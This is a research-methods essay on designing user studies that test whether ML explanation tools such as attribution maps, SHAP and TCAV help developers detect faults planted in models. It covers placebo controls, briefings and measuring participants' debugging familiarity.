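Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps of 15 methods with two "correct" maps for the bird-and-dog network. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first correct map gave all the weight to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored below 0.1. For the second correct map, the researchers weighted the first by what the method being tested highlighted when shown the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this map.

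They concluded that the maps revealed the reliance on backgrounds. The second comparison is fairly easy to pass, however, because each method is largely compared with itself. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82, although its maps had hardly changed when the 2018 experiments replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. A better check is whether a sound model's map looks different from the faulty model's. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues ran that check with a visible tag, and maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. With plain gradients on dog pictures, the similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag was 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. A participant who rejected the faulty model because of such a map would have had just as much reason to reject the sound one.

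Some faults did not show up in the maps. The 2020 study also flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each image's map under its right label with its map under the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer looking at the map would have had little chance of spotting the wrong label. Testing whether people can use a tool to find a fault it doesn't show is useful only for documenting what happens when they try.

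### The dog-breed study

For their user study, Adebayo and colleagues switched from birds and dogs to ten dog breeds. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants played the role of quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. After a short guide to the breeds and the interface, they saw four dogs at a time, each with the model's prediction and an attribution map. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and chose a reason from a list or wrote their own.

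The researchers used one sound model and four faulty conditions. In one faulty condition, they gave each breed its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. In the other three, they shuffled all the training labels, reset the model's top layer, or tested the sound model on breeds it had never seen.

| Median willingness to recommend | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
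|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most participants who saw the background model said the map did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended selling the model. The Integrated Gradients maps did not help, as participants gave the sound model an average rating of 2.8 and the faulty one 3.1. They rejected the models with the other faults much more firmly, usually citing wrong predictions.

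Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people rely mainly on predictions, even when they have attribution maps. Participants reported doing this, and it was sensible, because a model trained on shuffled labels will be wrong about nine times in ten and anyone who knows the breeds can reject it without a map. The researchers suggest that people might use maps more in a field they know less about. Only the background model tested the maps, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures and its predictions would have shown little sign of the fault. With that model, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps may well have helped, since the median was two points lower than for the sound model. But there was no group without maps, and participants could also have become suspicious because someone had visibly replaced the backgrounds in the pictures.

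One peer reviewer objected that the study left out how much participants knew about machine learning, what they had heard about the training data, and how the researchers had introduced the maps, any of which could explain the result. Someone trained in machine learning would be wary of misleading cues from the start. The objection is serious because the researchers recorded participants' experience, but their published analysis compares only the three kinds of map, not experienced and inexperienced people. The point about training data matters even more for a study of developers, who can normally look at that data. A developer who looked through the training pictures and saw that every beagle was in a canyon would not need an explanation tool to find the fault.

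Another reviewer noted that participants could give only one reason for each rating. Someone who had used both the map and the prediction would probably have chosen the prediction because it was more obvious. The reviewer suggested showing only pictures that the model classified correctly, so that participants would have to rely on the map alone.

### Four ways to put the question

Once the fault is in place, the researchers have to decide what to ask. Idahl and colleagues describe four set-ups from earlier work:

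| Set-up | What participants get | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Predictions and explanations from a faulty model | They name the wrong reason and do not trust the model |
| Model comparison | Explanations of two models with similar validation scores, one of them faulty | They choose the sound one |
| Identify and improve | Predictions and explanations from a faulty model, and a way to mark or remove features | The retrained model does better on test data |
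| Data contamination | Training data in which some examples are faulty | They find the faulty examples, and correcting these improves the model |

The husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is an example of "identify and trust". It is quick to run, but it also needs some sound models, as in the dog-breed study, or participants who distrust every model would get a perfect score. A forced choice between shipping and rejecting would also be easier to score than a five-point scale, on which unsure participants can choose 3.

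When participants compare two models, suspicion alone doesn't help them, because they have to pick one. They also know that one model is better, information that a developer with a single candidate for release doesn't have. The set-up suits developers choosing between versions.

The "identify and improve" task is the closest to a developer's job. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked the concepts they thought a model should not be using, in six sessions that covered two image data sets and two kinds of model. The score in such a study depends on the retraining method as well as the participant. A participant might mark every bad concept and still score poorly because the retraining was ineffective, so researchers should also report how many planted faults participants marked.

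The fourth set-up suits tools that rank training examples by their influence on the model. In a small test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that someone working down such a ranking would have to check 11% of the training set on average to find mislabelled images. Someone checking in random order would have to go through about half the images, on average, to reach any particular one.

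None of the four set-ups specifies which inputs participants see. Many researchers show only inputs that contain the fault, and Idahl and colleagues argue that this makes tools look better than they are. In their own example, fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word "movie", and the explanations of the others looked normal. At that rate, a developer who inspected 20 reviews at random would have roughly an even chance of seeing the word ($1 - 0.967^{20} \approx 0.49$). If researchers instead pick reviews that contain the word, they have already done the hardest part of the search. To test a tool as developers would use it, either the participants or the tool should choose which inputs to inspect.

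### Naming the fault in advance

Researchers can also give away the answer in the briefing. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when an engineer receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. One group knew which misleading cues a dog-breed classifier might be using and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from a method called TCAV, the most influential training examples, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as a tag. The ratings again went from 1 to 5, and these are the medians:

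| | Sound model, cues not named | Faulty model, cues not named | Sound model, cues named | Faulty model, cues named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when warned about the cue. This makes sense because TCAV can only find a cue that someone has thought to test, and the briefing named it. A study that included only the warned condition would have concluded that TCAV helps people find faults, when it had only helped them confirm one. Checking for a named cue is much easier than searching for an unknown one, which is what developers usually have to do. Naming the cue is still not enough to make a poor tool work, since the SmoothGrad group gave the same ratings with and without the warning.

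Among people who had no warning, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those with only predictions rated the two the same. This is partly encouraging, but a median rating of 3 means the testers with explanations were undecided about the faulty model, and so too unsure to stop a release.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown faults, but people can't see it. They trained 100 image classifiers with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained another network to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier it came from. When the cue was a stripe, this network correctly identified the source of 83% of heat maps from classifiers new to it, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures of the affected class without the stripe, it was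 right 90% of the time. They also criticized the similarity scores in the 2022 study. In one of their tests, ideal heat maps got 0.991 on the score meant for unknown faults, and random ones got 0.996.

This criticism seems right, and their method is a good way to check whether an explanation contains any trace of a planted fault. It provides weaker evidence about unknown faults, because the network that stood in for the user had practised on explanations from 70 classifiers with exactly the same cue, and no developer gets such training. To brief human participants fairly, researchers would tell them that some of the models have faults and some do not, without naming the kind of fault. Researchers could also plant several different kinds, so that participants who find the first do not just look for it again.

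### Comparison groups

Each kind of comparison group rules out a different alternative to the claim that the explanation helped:

| What the comparison group gets | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The task material, with no predictions or explanations | People would have done as well without the model's output |
| Predictions only | The predictions helped, and the explanation added nothing |
| A placebo explanation | Any extra display would have helped, by slowing people down or raising their expectations |
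| A deliberately wrong explanation | People accept whatever the explanation shows |
| The tools they already use | The new tool is better than nothing but no better than current practice |

Leaving out the predictions-only group is a common mistake. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022) cite a well-known experiment in which five anaesthesiologists got better at anticipating low blood oxygen with an AI system that explained its warnings. The experiment compared them only with anaesthesiologists who had no system, so the warnings alone could have produced the whole improvement.

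Very few studies of explanations use placebos, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). The design of a placebo depends on the kind of explanation being tested. For a chess assistant that recommends moves, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew from the recommendation. The real explanation of the same move was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They argue that almost any explanation will make users more satisfied than none, so a comparison with no explanation is too easy a test. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends including a group without explanations and, when a study compares several methods, a group with random explanations.

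Unlike a placebo, which contains no information, a deliberately wrong explanation contains false information. Researchers could swap the maps of a sound and a faulty model, or rearrange a tool's display as Kaur and colleagues (2020) did with data scientists. If participants do equally well with right and wrong explanations, they are not using them. If they do much worse with the wrong ones, they are relying on explanations without checking them, which is dangerous with any tool that is sometimes unfaithful.

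The comparison with existing tools is the hardest test to pass and the most relevant to a developer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even for fairly ordinary classes of model. They add that once the task is clearly defined, running the model many times on suitable inputs can work better. In the dog-breed study, a developer could have pasted a beagle onto snow and checked the prediction. Participants in the comparison group should be free to run tests like this.

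### What placebo experiments have found

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran the placebo experiment closest to a release decision, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They recruited 796 crowd workers to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. For each of ten listings, workers saw both models' predictions and errors, with a bar chart of each model's most important features. They then chose the model they expected to do better on new listings.

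Some workers saw charts of SHAP scores for a black-box model. Others saw charts of the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple linear models that need no separate explanation. Others saw placebo charts, which looked the same but showed random numbers. Half of the conditions used 19 numerical features, and the rest added eight more, mostly categories such as the type of room.

| | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features | Real accuracy gap, 19 features | Real accuracy gap, 27 features |
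|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | | |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Overall, workers were right 54.8% of the time with the placebo and 61.6% with SHAP. With 27 features, the placebo group was right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers who learned nothing from the chart chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, almost exactly matching the placebo group's accuracy. Without a placebo group, the 69.5% for SHAP with 27 features would have looked like an improvement of nearly 20 percentage points over guessing, but it is about 9 points above the placebo. Workers who saw the real ridge weights for 27 features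 did 13.5 points worse than those who saw random numbers.

The comparison between SHAP and the simple models is less convincing. The last two columns show how much more accurate the New York model was on the test listings. For ridge and lasso with 19 features, the difference was only about 0.01, too small to expect anyone to identify the better model. The difference was much larger for the models that SHAP explained, which may be why workers did better with them. Researchers who compare explanation methods should use the same pair of models for each. The experiment also had no group without charts, so it can show that workers did worse with some explanations than with random numbers, but not that they did worse than they would have with no charts.

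Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a placebo experiment with three professional fraud analysts, who are experts in fraud rather than model developers. The analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop, 500 in each condition, and could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Declining an honest $100 purchase counted as a loss of $80, and approving a fraudulent purchase of the same amount counted as a loss of $300.

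| Analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Data and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Also TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

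The risk score made the analysts faster. Adding real explanations (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) slowed them down again without improving their decisions. These explanations did no better than a list of random features or of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. But the analysts felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, so LIME would have looked successful if the researchers had asked only about confidence.

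The placebos did not convince the analysts, who rated the quality of the information lower with them than with no explanation. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) warns that a placebo control may not be possible when participants can easily identify the placebo, because they stop expecting it to help. It recommends asking participants what they expect before they start. For image models, the maps that Guided Backpropagation produces from an untrained network might make a better placebo, since they look convincing but contain no information about the trained model. The order of the conditions is another problem. The analysts worked through one kind of explanation at a time, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos, and may have learned to ignore explanations along the way.

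Real explanations sometimes clearly beat a placebo. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, and had crowd workers learn to predict its answers. The placebo was a map of the parts of each picture that naturally draw the eye. By the third session, workers were right about 63% of the time without maps, 61% with the placebo and 84% with GradCAM maps. The maps were hidden during the test, so workers had to rely on what they had learned about the model's rule. But in a harder task with everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, none of the six methods improved workers' predictions compared with having no map. In both tasks, workers only had to predict the model's answers, not decide whether it was fit for release.

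### Realism and a known answer

A planted fault is often unrealistic in ways that affect the result. It may be more obvious than a real one, more common in the inputs that participants see, or the only thing wrong with the model. Small changes towards realism can reverse a finding. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), explanations appeared to restore accuracy that three fraud analysts had lost by relying on a risk score. Half of the purchases they reviewed were fraudulent, and they could only approve or decline each one. Amarasinghe and colleagues later tested the same analysts on purchases from the same shop, but used the real fraud rate of 15%, allowed a third option and measured money instead of correct answers. The benefit disappeared. Because they made these changes together and also used more purchases, it is not clear which change was responsible.

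Planting faults is still useful because a fully realistic task often has no answer key. If developers examine a real model and report three problems, nobody knows how many they missed. The fraud study avoided this because the shop's records showed which purchases were fraudulent. A debugging study could similarly use faults that a company found in its own models after release. Researchers would give participants the version from before the repair, along with the test results and training data that the original team had. The fault would be real and known to the researchers, though the model could have others they didn't know about. Such cases are probably hard to obtain, and researchers would have to exclude participants who had heard of the incident.

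Researchers who plant a fault in a model may not know about its other faults, so they can score a correct answer as wrong. In the 2022 study, "normal" meant that a model did not rely on a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. Such a model might still have learned some other shortcut from the dog pictures, and a participant who noticed it would have been marked down for rejecting a model labelled normal. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for reasons as well as ratings, and by testing any unexpected fault that participants report before counting it as a false alarm.

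## Choosing participants and measuring what they already know about debugging

A planted fault may be obvious to one participant and almost impossible for another to find, depending on what each knew before the study. Researchers often record this knowledge as a single number, such as years of experience. But at least four kinds of prior knowledge can affect the result when the study tests an explanation tool, and a participant may have plenty of one kind and none of another.

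### Four kinds of prior familiarity

Developers learn some debugging concepts, such as failure and fault, from ordinary software. A failure is wrong behaviour that somebody notices, and a fault is the defect that causes it. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, gave professional programmers a program that printed a sales report. In one version, the report kept repeating the branch number (the failure) because the program lacked a statement to reset a flag (the fault).

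Developers trace a failure to its fault by testing hypotheses. Someone who suspects the flag can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line, and read the flag's value there. A program slice narrows the search to the statements that could have affected a particular value, so a slice for the branch number would leave out the code that adds up the sales. For *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, Hirsch and Hofer (2021) collected 102 reports from programmers about bugs they had just fixed. Most described reproducing the failure, observing the program and deducing the cause, and they relied mainly on breakpoints, step-by-step execution and print statements. While 68% said the fault had been easy to fix, only 39% said it had been easy to locate. Most of the answers came from former fellow students of the researchers, so these habits may not be typical.

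Faults specific to machine learning often involve no faulty line of code. Leakage means that the training data contains information the model won't have when people use it. For example, records for predicting an infection might include the antibiotic that a doctor prescribed after diagnosing it. Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, such as wolves labelled as huskies. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a link between the word "Posting" and atheism.

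A person can train models for years without much practice at finding faults in them. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers who maintain neural networks, one of whom had also worked in industry. They often traced problems to badly formed input data, and some debugged with print statements, logs and their own scripts. One had noticed that a model did poorly on names from a particular ethnic group, and retrained it with more of those names. Another complained that tutorials teach people to build a model but not what might go wrong with it. Four interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they are a reason not to assume that anyone who has built a model can debug one.

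Familiarity with the display means knowing how to read a particular chart. In a SHAP chart for one message, a bar extending to the right means that a word raised the output for that message. Someone used to charts of overall importance might think the word matters to the model in general.

Finally, participants may know the application domain. A doctor would probably be suspicious of a model that treats asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia, but a software developer might not. Vessey chose a simple sales report so that knowledge of the business would make little difference. Researchers testing a tool for medical models can't avoid the problem this way.

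### How familiarity changes a result

Familiarity with debugging can affect the results in at least four ways, each of which should produce a different pattern in the data. Suppose some participants use an explanation tool, others use only their ordinary tools, and the researchers divide both groups by familiarity with debugging. The invented percentages below give the share of participants who find the fault without and with the tool.

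| What familiarity does | Less familiar | More familiar | Further sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets people form the question that the explanation answers | 30% → 30% | 40% → 70% | The difference shrinks when everyone receives the question in advance |
| Lets people find the fault without the tool | 30% → 60% | 80% → 80% | Familiar participants name the fault before they see an explanation |
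| Leads people to read a high score as the location or cause of the fault | 30% → 30% | 60% → 40% | They do worse only when the top-scoring feature is harmless, and their false alarms name that feature |
| Raises ratings because the tool looks like one they know | 40% → 50% | 40% → 50% | Familiar participants give higher ratings, even to a placebo in the same format |

An attribution map is useful to a participant who wonders whether the background of a picture matters, but another participant may see nothing in the same map to investigate. The 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues is consistent with this, because participants using TCAV clearly rejected the faulty model only after the researchers had named the possible cues. Similarly, a participant in the software experiment in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, by Alaboudi and LaToza, found suggested fault locations helpful only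 when she was "slightly confused", and wanted more than a line number when she had no clue.

Familiarity can also have the opposite effect, when participants already know enough not to need the tool. A developer who looks through the training data, for example, may notice that every beagle is in a canyon. Research on teaching describes a similar "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners is redundant or harmful for people who know more. If some familiar participants ask better questions and others no longer need the tool, the two effects can cancel out, and researchers may wrongly conclude that familiarity makes no difference. They can separate the two effects by asking participants to write down what they suspect before showing them any explanation. Alaboudi and LaToza collected hypotheses at three stages, starting before participants had seen the code.

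People with experience of fault localization are particularly at risk of misreading Shapley scores. Fault localization tools rank the places in a program most likely to contain the fault, so developers look first at the top of the list. They may therefore assume that the feature with the highest Shapley score is the fault, when it may have a high score for a good reason. To detect this mistake, researchers need some models in which the highest-scoring feature is harmless. If the planted fault always has the highest score, participants who misread the chart will still get the right answer.

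### What people with an AI background see in numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that training in AI changes how people read explanations. Its participants were 96 students from a university course on AI and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone had to pass a screening that combined a knowledge test, self-ratings and a question about previous AI classes. They then watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots took the same actions, but one gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and a third displayed numbers.

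The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. Nobody told the participants this, or which number belonged to which action. Even with labels, Q-values would show only which action the robot preferred, not why it came to prefer that action.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, and explained their rankings. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but also more intelligent. Across all five rankings, their odds of placing it higher were about twice those of participants without an AI background. Many of the AI students believed they could use the numbers to diagnose the robot if it failed. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. The other group also trusted the numbers too much, in some cases because they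 took their own failure to understand them as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

The students had recently taken exams on the concepts behind Q-values, but only a small minority worked out how the robot used the numbers. Their training seems to have made more of them confident that they could interpret the display than able to interpret it correctly. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier discussion of the same experiment, warns that a dishonest designer could exploit this trust by manipulating the numbers.

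The experiment is weaker evidence about debugging because nobody had to find a fault, so it can't show that the students would have made worse decisions. The two groups also came from different places, a university course and an online labour market, and may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI. Still, the students' written reasons refer directly to their training. *Sensible AI* (2022) describes the same risk more generally, saying that people's background in machine learning sets expectations that can lead them to use explanations too much or too little. Kaur and colleagues (2020) saw related problems among working data scientists.

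Familiarity may also raise ratings without improving performance, as in Verheyden and colleagues' study of the FairAware dashboard. Part of the difference in ratings could come from people who tend to choose high numbers on every scale. Researchers can check for this by measuring familiarity with a test instead of a self-rating.

### Experts and novices at debugging

Vessey's experiment is an early example of how poorly job experience can predict debugging skill. The 16 participants worked at one government computer centre in Brisbane. They each received a program, some input data, and the correct and incorrect reports, and thought aloud while they looked for the fault. Half had a version with the fault high in the program's structure, and the rest had a similar fault lower down.

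Managers had classified eight of the programmers as experts and eight as novices, mainly by how long they had held a programming job. Vessey then made a second classification from the recordings by counting how often people switched between activities, went back to the original problem, or moved to another part of the program. Vessey classed those who worked smoothly as experts, on the theory that experts grasp whole sections of a program as single units, or chunks, and don't need to keep rereading them. The two classifications agreed on only 10 of the 16 people. The fastest programmer, who took under nine minutes, had been in the profession for two weeks.

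| Average time to find and confirm the fault | Fault high in the structure | Fault lower down |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by how they worked | 15 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Novices, by how they worked | 20 minutes | 36 minutes |

An analysis that used Vessey's classification and the position of the fault accounted for 73.7% of the variation in time, compared with 36.1% for the managers' classification. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the managers because people who take longer have more time to go back and forth, so Vessey's measure of expertise partly depends on the time it is used to explain. The method would be more convincing if researchers classified people by observing them on one task and then used the classification to predict their performance on another.

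The table also shows that the choice of fault matters. Skill made a difference of five minutes for one fault and about 20 for the other, so researchers using only the easier fault might have concluded that skill hardly mattered. One novice took 13 and a half minutes to identify the harder fault and another 25 to convince himself that he was right. A tool that pointed him to the correct line would have saved him only the time he spent finding it.

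In a companion paper, Vessey concluded that experts respond to the data in front of them, while novices' early ideas about a bug's cause hold them back. This may be a problem for explanation tools, since an attribution map can easily supply such an idea. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023), a review of earlier work, found that programming experience often affects how well people understand code, although twelve studies detected no such effect.

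### Few studies test whether familiarity changes a tool's effect

A moderator is a characteristic of participants that changes the size of a tool's effect. Many researchers record experience without testing whether it acts as one. Let $y$ be the percentage of participants who find the fault, let $T$ be 1 with the tool and 0 without it, and let $F$ be 1 for familiar participants and 0 for the others. Then

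$$y = b_0 + b_1T + b_2F + b_3TF.$$

The last term is the moderating effect. In the invented example where familiarity lets people form the right question, $b_0 = 30$, $b_1 = 0$, $b_2 = 10$ and $b_3 = 30$. The tool adds nothing for less familiar people and 30 points for more familiar people. If researchers leave out the last term, they have only "controlled for" familiarity. With groups of equal size, they would report that the tool adds 15 points, which is wrong for both groups. Alaboudi and LaToza controlled for experience and technical knowledge in this way, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the debugging aids worked better for people who knew more.

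None of the experiments on explanation tools described so far both measured participants' familiarity with debugging and tested whether it changed the tool's effect. Even in research on ordinary programming, researchers seldom measure the relevant skill. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) identified 63 studies that considered participants' experience, but only ten of these considered experience with the specific task.

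Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, came closest, although they studied Python error messages rather than explanations of models. They gave 103 online participants an eight-question test of debugging skill, then one of four short programs to repair within three attempts. Participants saw either the standard error message or one of two versions rewritten by a small language model. One version was short and practical, while the other explained the likely cause in more detail, which the researchers thought might suit less skilled programmers.

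| Repaired the program | Standard message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower skill | 46% (6 of 13) | 54% (7 of 13) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| Higher skill | 68% (15 of 22) | 82% (18 of 22) | 90% (19 of 21) |

The longer message seems to have helped skilled participants, although it was meant for less skilled ones. The repair rate was 22 points higher than with the standard message among skilled participants and 4 points lower among the less skilled. The difference between those two effects is about 27 points, but with groups this small the 95% margin of error is about 45 points either way. The pattern would fit the idea that people need some skill before they can use an explanation, but it could also be due to chance. Moraru and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in repairs and drew no conclusion about which message style suits which participants.

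The ratings were much clearer. Both skill groups found the short rewrite less demanding in some respect than the standard message, so a study that measured only ratings would have reported a success. Moraru and colleagues suggest that a clear message makes the error easier to read about but not easier to fix. A developer still has to connect the message to the program and work out what to change. The same could well be true of a clear attribution chart.

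### Measuring familiarity

For *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 2001 to 2010 that reported experiments related to program comprehension. The most common measure was years of experience, which 47 papers used. Another 45 did not mention experience, and 39 reported measuring it but did not explain how. Only three gave participants a test beforehand.

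They then asked 128 students the usual questions about experience and had them solve programming tasks. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) made a similar comparison with 37 participants, who had to understand short pieces of Java code. The numbers below are correlations with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Feigenspan and colleagues | *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy* |
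|---|---|---|
| Years of programming | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Years of professional programming | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Number of programming languages | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Self-rating on a scale from 1 to 10 | 0.54 | |
| Self-rating against classmates or peers | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Self-rating against a professional with long experience | 0.29 | 0.38 |

In both studies, people's ratings of themselves against classmates or peers were a better measure than years of programming. Ratings against an experienced professional were less useful, and among the students they were slightly worse than years. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) found much the same. People who thought themselves good programmers were better at working out what code does, while years of Java experience predicted nothing reliably. Feigenspan and colleagues caution that their result comes from second-year students and that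 years may be a better measure among professionals. According to *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018), whether years can stand in even for self-rated expertise depends on participants' backgrounds.

A self-rating is therefore worth collecting, but it isn't enough. Even the correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in performance. People also compare themselves with different classmates or colleagues, so a 4 out of 5 at one company may mean the same as a 2 at another. And because these questions were about programming in general, a confident programmer who has never seen leakage could still rate their debugging skill highly, since nothing in the question brought leakage to mind.

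A short knowledge test can cover the four kinds of familiarity separately:

| Kind of familiarity | Example question |
|---|---|
| Software debugging | A report shows the wrong total. Which of these five statements could have affected it? |
| Faults in machine learning | A model predicts which customers will cancel. One input is the date of the final invoice. What could go wrong? |
| The display | What does this bar tell you about this prediction? |
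| The domain | Would you expect asthma to raise or lower the risk of death from pneumonia? |

The questions should not give away the planted fault. Alaboudi and LaToza wrote nine multiple-choice questions about the technologies in their tasks but left out anything directly related to the faults. They included "I do not know" as an answer, which should reduce guessing. Scores ranged from 1 to 8, so the test separated people who might all have called themselves web developers. Moraru and colleagues started with 56 questions, tried them on other people, and kept the eight that were suitably difficult and best distinguished strong from weak participants. In the main experiment, the correlation between test scores and successful repairs was 0.37. The best self-ratings in the other studies did at least as well, although the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison.

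The most direct way to measure debugging skill is a pre-task, in which everyone debugs a model without the explanation tool before the experiment begins. Researchers can then pair people with similar scores and randomly give the tool to one of each pair. A pre-task also shows how people search for faults, which Vessey's work suggests is more informative than their job history. It can teach participants what to look for, so it should contain a different kind of fault from the main task. It also takes time, so if participants can spare only an hour, a ten-minute test and a few questions about recent work are probably a better choice.

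Researchers also have to check that applicants are practitioners. Zohra and Johnson received 228 responses to an online sign-up form and removed 56 of them using a simple attention question. They asked some of the remaining people to describe a debugging episode in detail and invited those who gave clear, specific answers. One person described checking the smallest and largest values in each layer of a network to find where the numbers were growing out of control. Applicants can now have a chatbot write such an answer, so it would be safer to ask for the description in a short call.

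### What a tutorial can equalize

A tutorial can teach everyone to read the display and operate the tool, and a quiz can check whether they learned. The tutorial can also correct a predictable mistake, for instance by showing that a harmless feature can have a high score. Vessey gave participants a practice task, as did Alaboudi and LaToza, so that unfamiliarity with the procedure would not affect the results.

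A 20-minute tutorial cannot replace years of finding faults in models or treating patients. The AI students in the study by Ehsan and colleagues had studied the relevant concepts for an exam, and most still could not interpret the unlabelled numbers. A tutorial that lists the faults to look for gives participants the question that an experienced developer would have had to form alone. The comparison group should receive training of the same length on its own tools, or the experiment will partly measure the benefit of training. If participants needed the tutorial to succeed, the result applies to the tool and tutorial together, and the tool's makers should supply both.

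### Students and professionals

Many studies use students because they are available and cost little to recruit, but software-engineering researchers have long disagreed about whether this is acceptable. Salman, Misirli and Juristo (*Are Students Representatives of Professionals in Software Engineering Experiments?*, 2015) compared the code that students and professionals wrote in experiments on test-driven development, in which developers write tests before the code itself. Both groups performed similarly when the method was new to them. Falessi, Juristo and colleagues (*Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals in Experiments*, 2018) argued that neither population is better in absolute terms, and that researchers should describe which part of the developer population their participants represent. Most of the researchers they surveyed did not share their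 view that using professionals also has drawbacks.

Similar average performance does not by itself justify studying students in place of professionals, because a tool might help experienced people and distract beginners. An experiment with students would then lead to the wrong conclusion about professionals, even if it were otherwise perfect. Moraru and colleagues found a hint of such a reversal in repair rates, but their groups were too small to establish one.

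The labels "student" and "professional" are also unreliable guides to skill. Alaboudi and LaToza recruited from a graduate course, and their participants had between 0 and 20 years of experience in industry. All of Vessey's participants were professionals, and the slowest took more than four times as long as the fastest. A graduate student who trains models every day may know more about label noise than a software engineer with 15 years' experience, but much less about maintaining a large system. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether participants have the familiarity that the claim requires than whether they are students. Students are a reasonable choice for testing whether newcomers can learn a display, but a poor choice for testing a claim about experienced model developers unless a test or pre-task shows that they have comparable skill.

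| Claim | Whom to recruit | What to measure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| People can learn to read the display | Developers or machine-learning students who have not used it | Ability to read similar charts |
| The tool helps beginners find faults in models | Students or junior developers with little debugging practice | Knowledge of machine-learning faults, to exclude people who already have it |
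| The tool helps software developers who are new to machine learning | Working developers who have debugged software but not models | Software debugging and machine-learning faults, tested separately |
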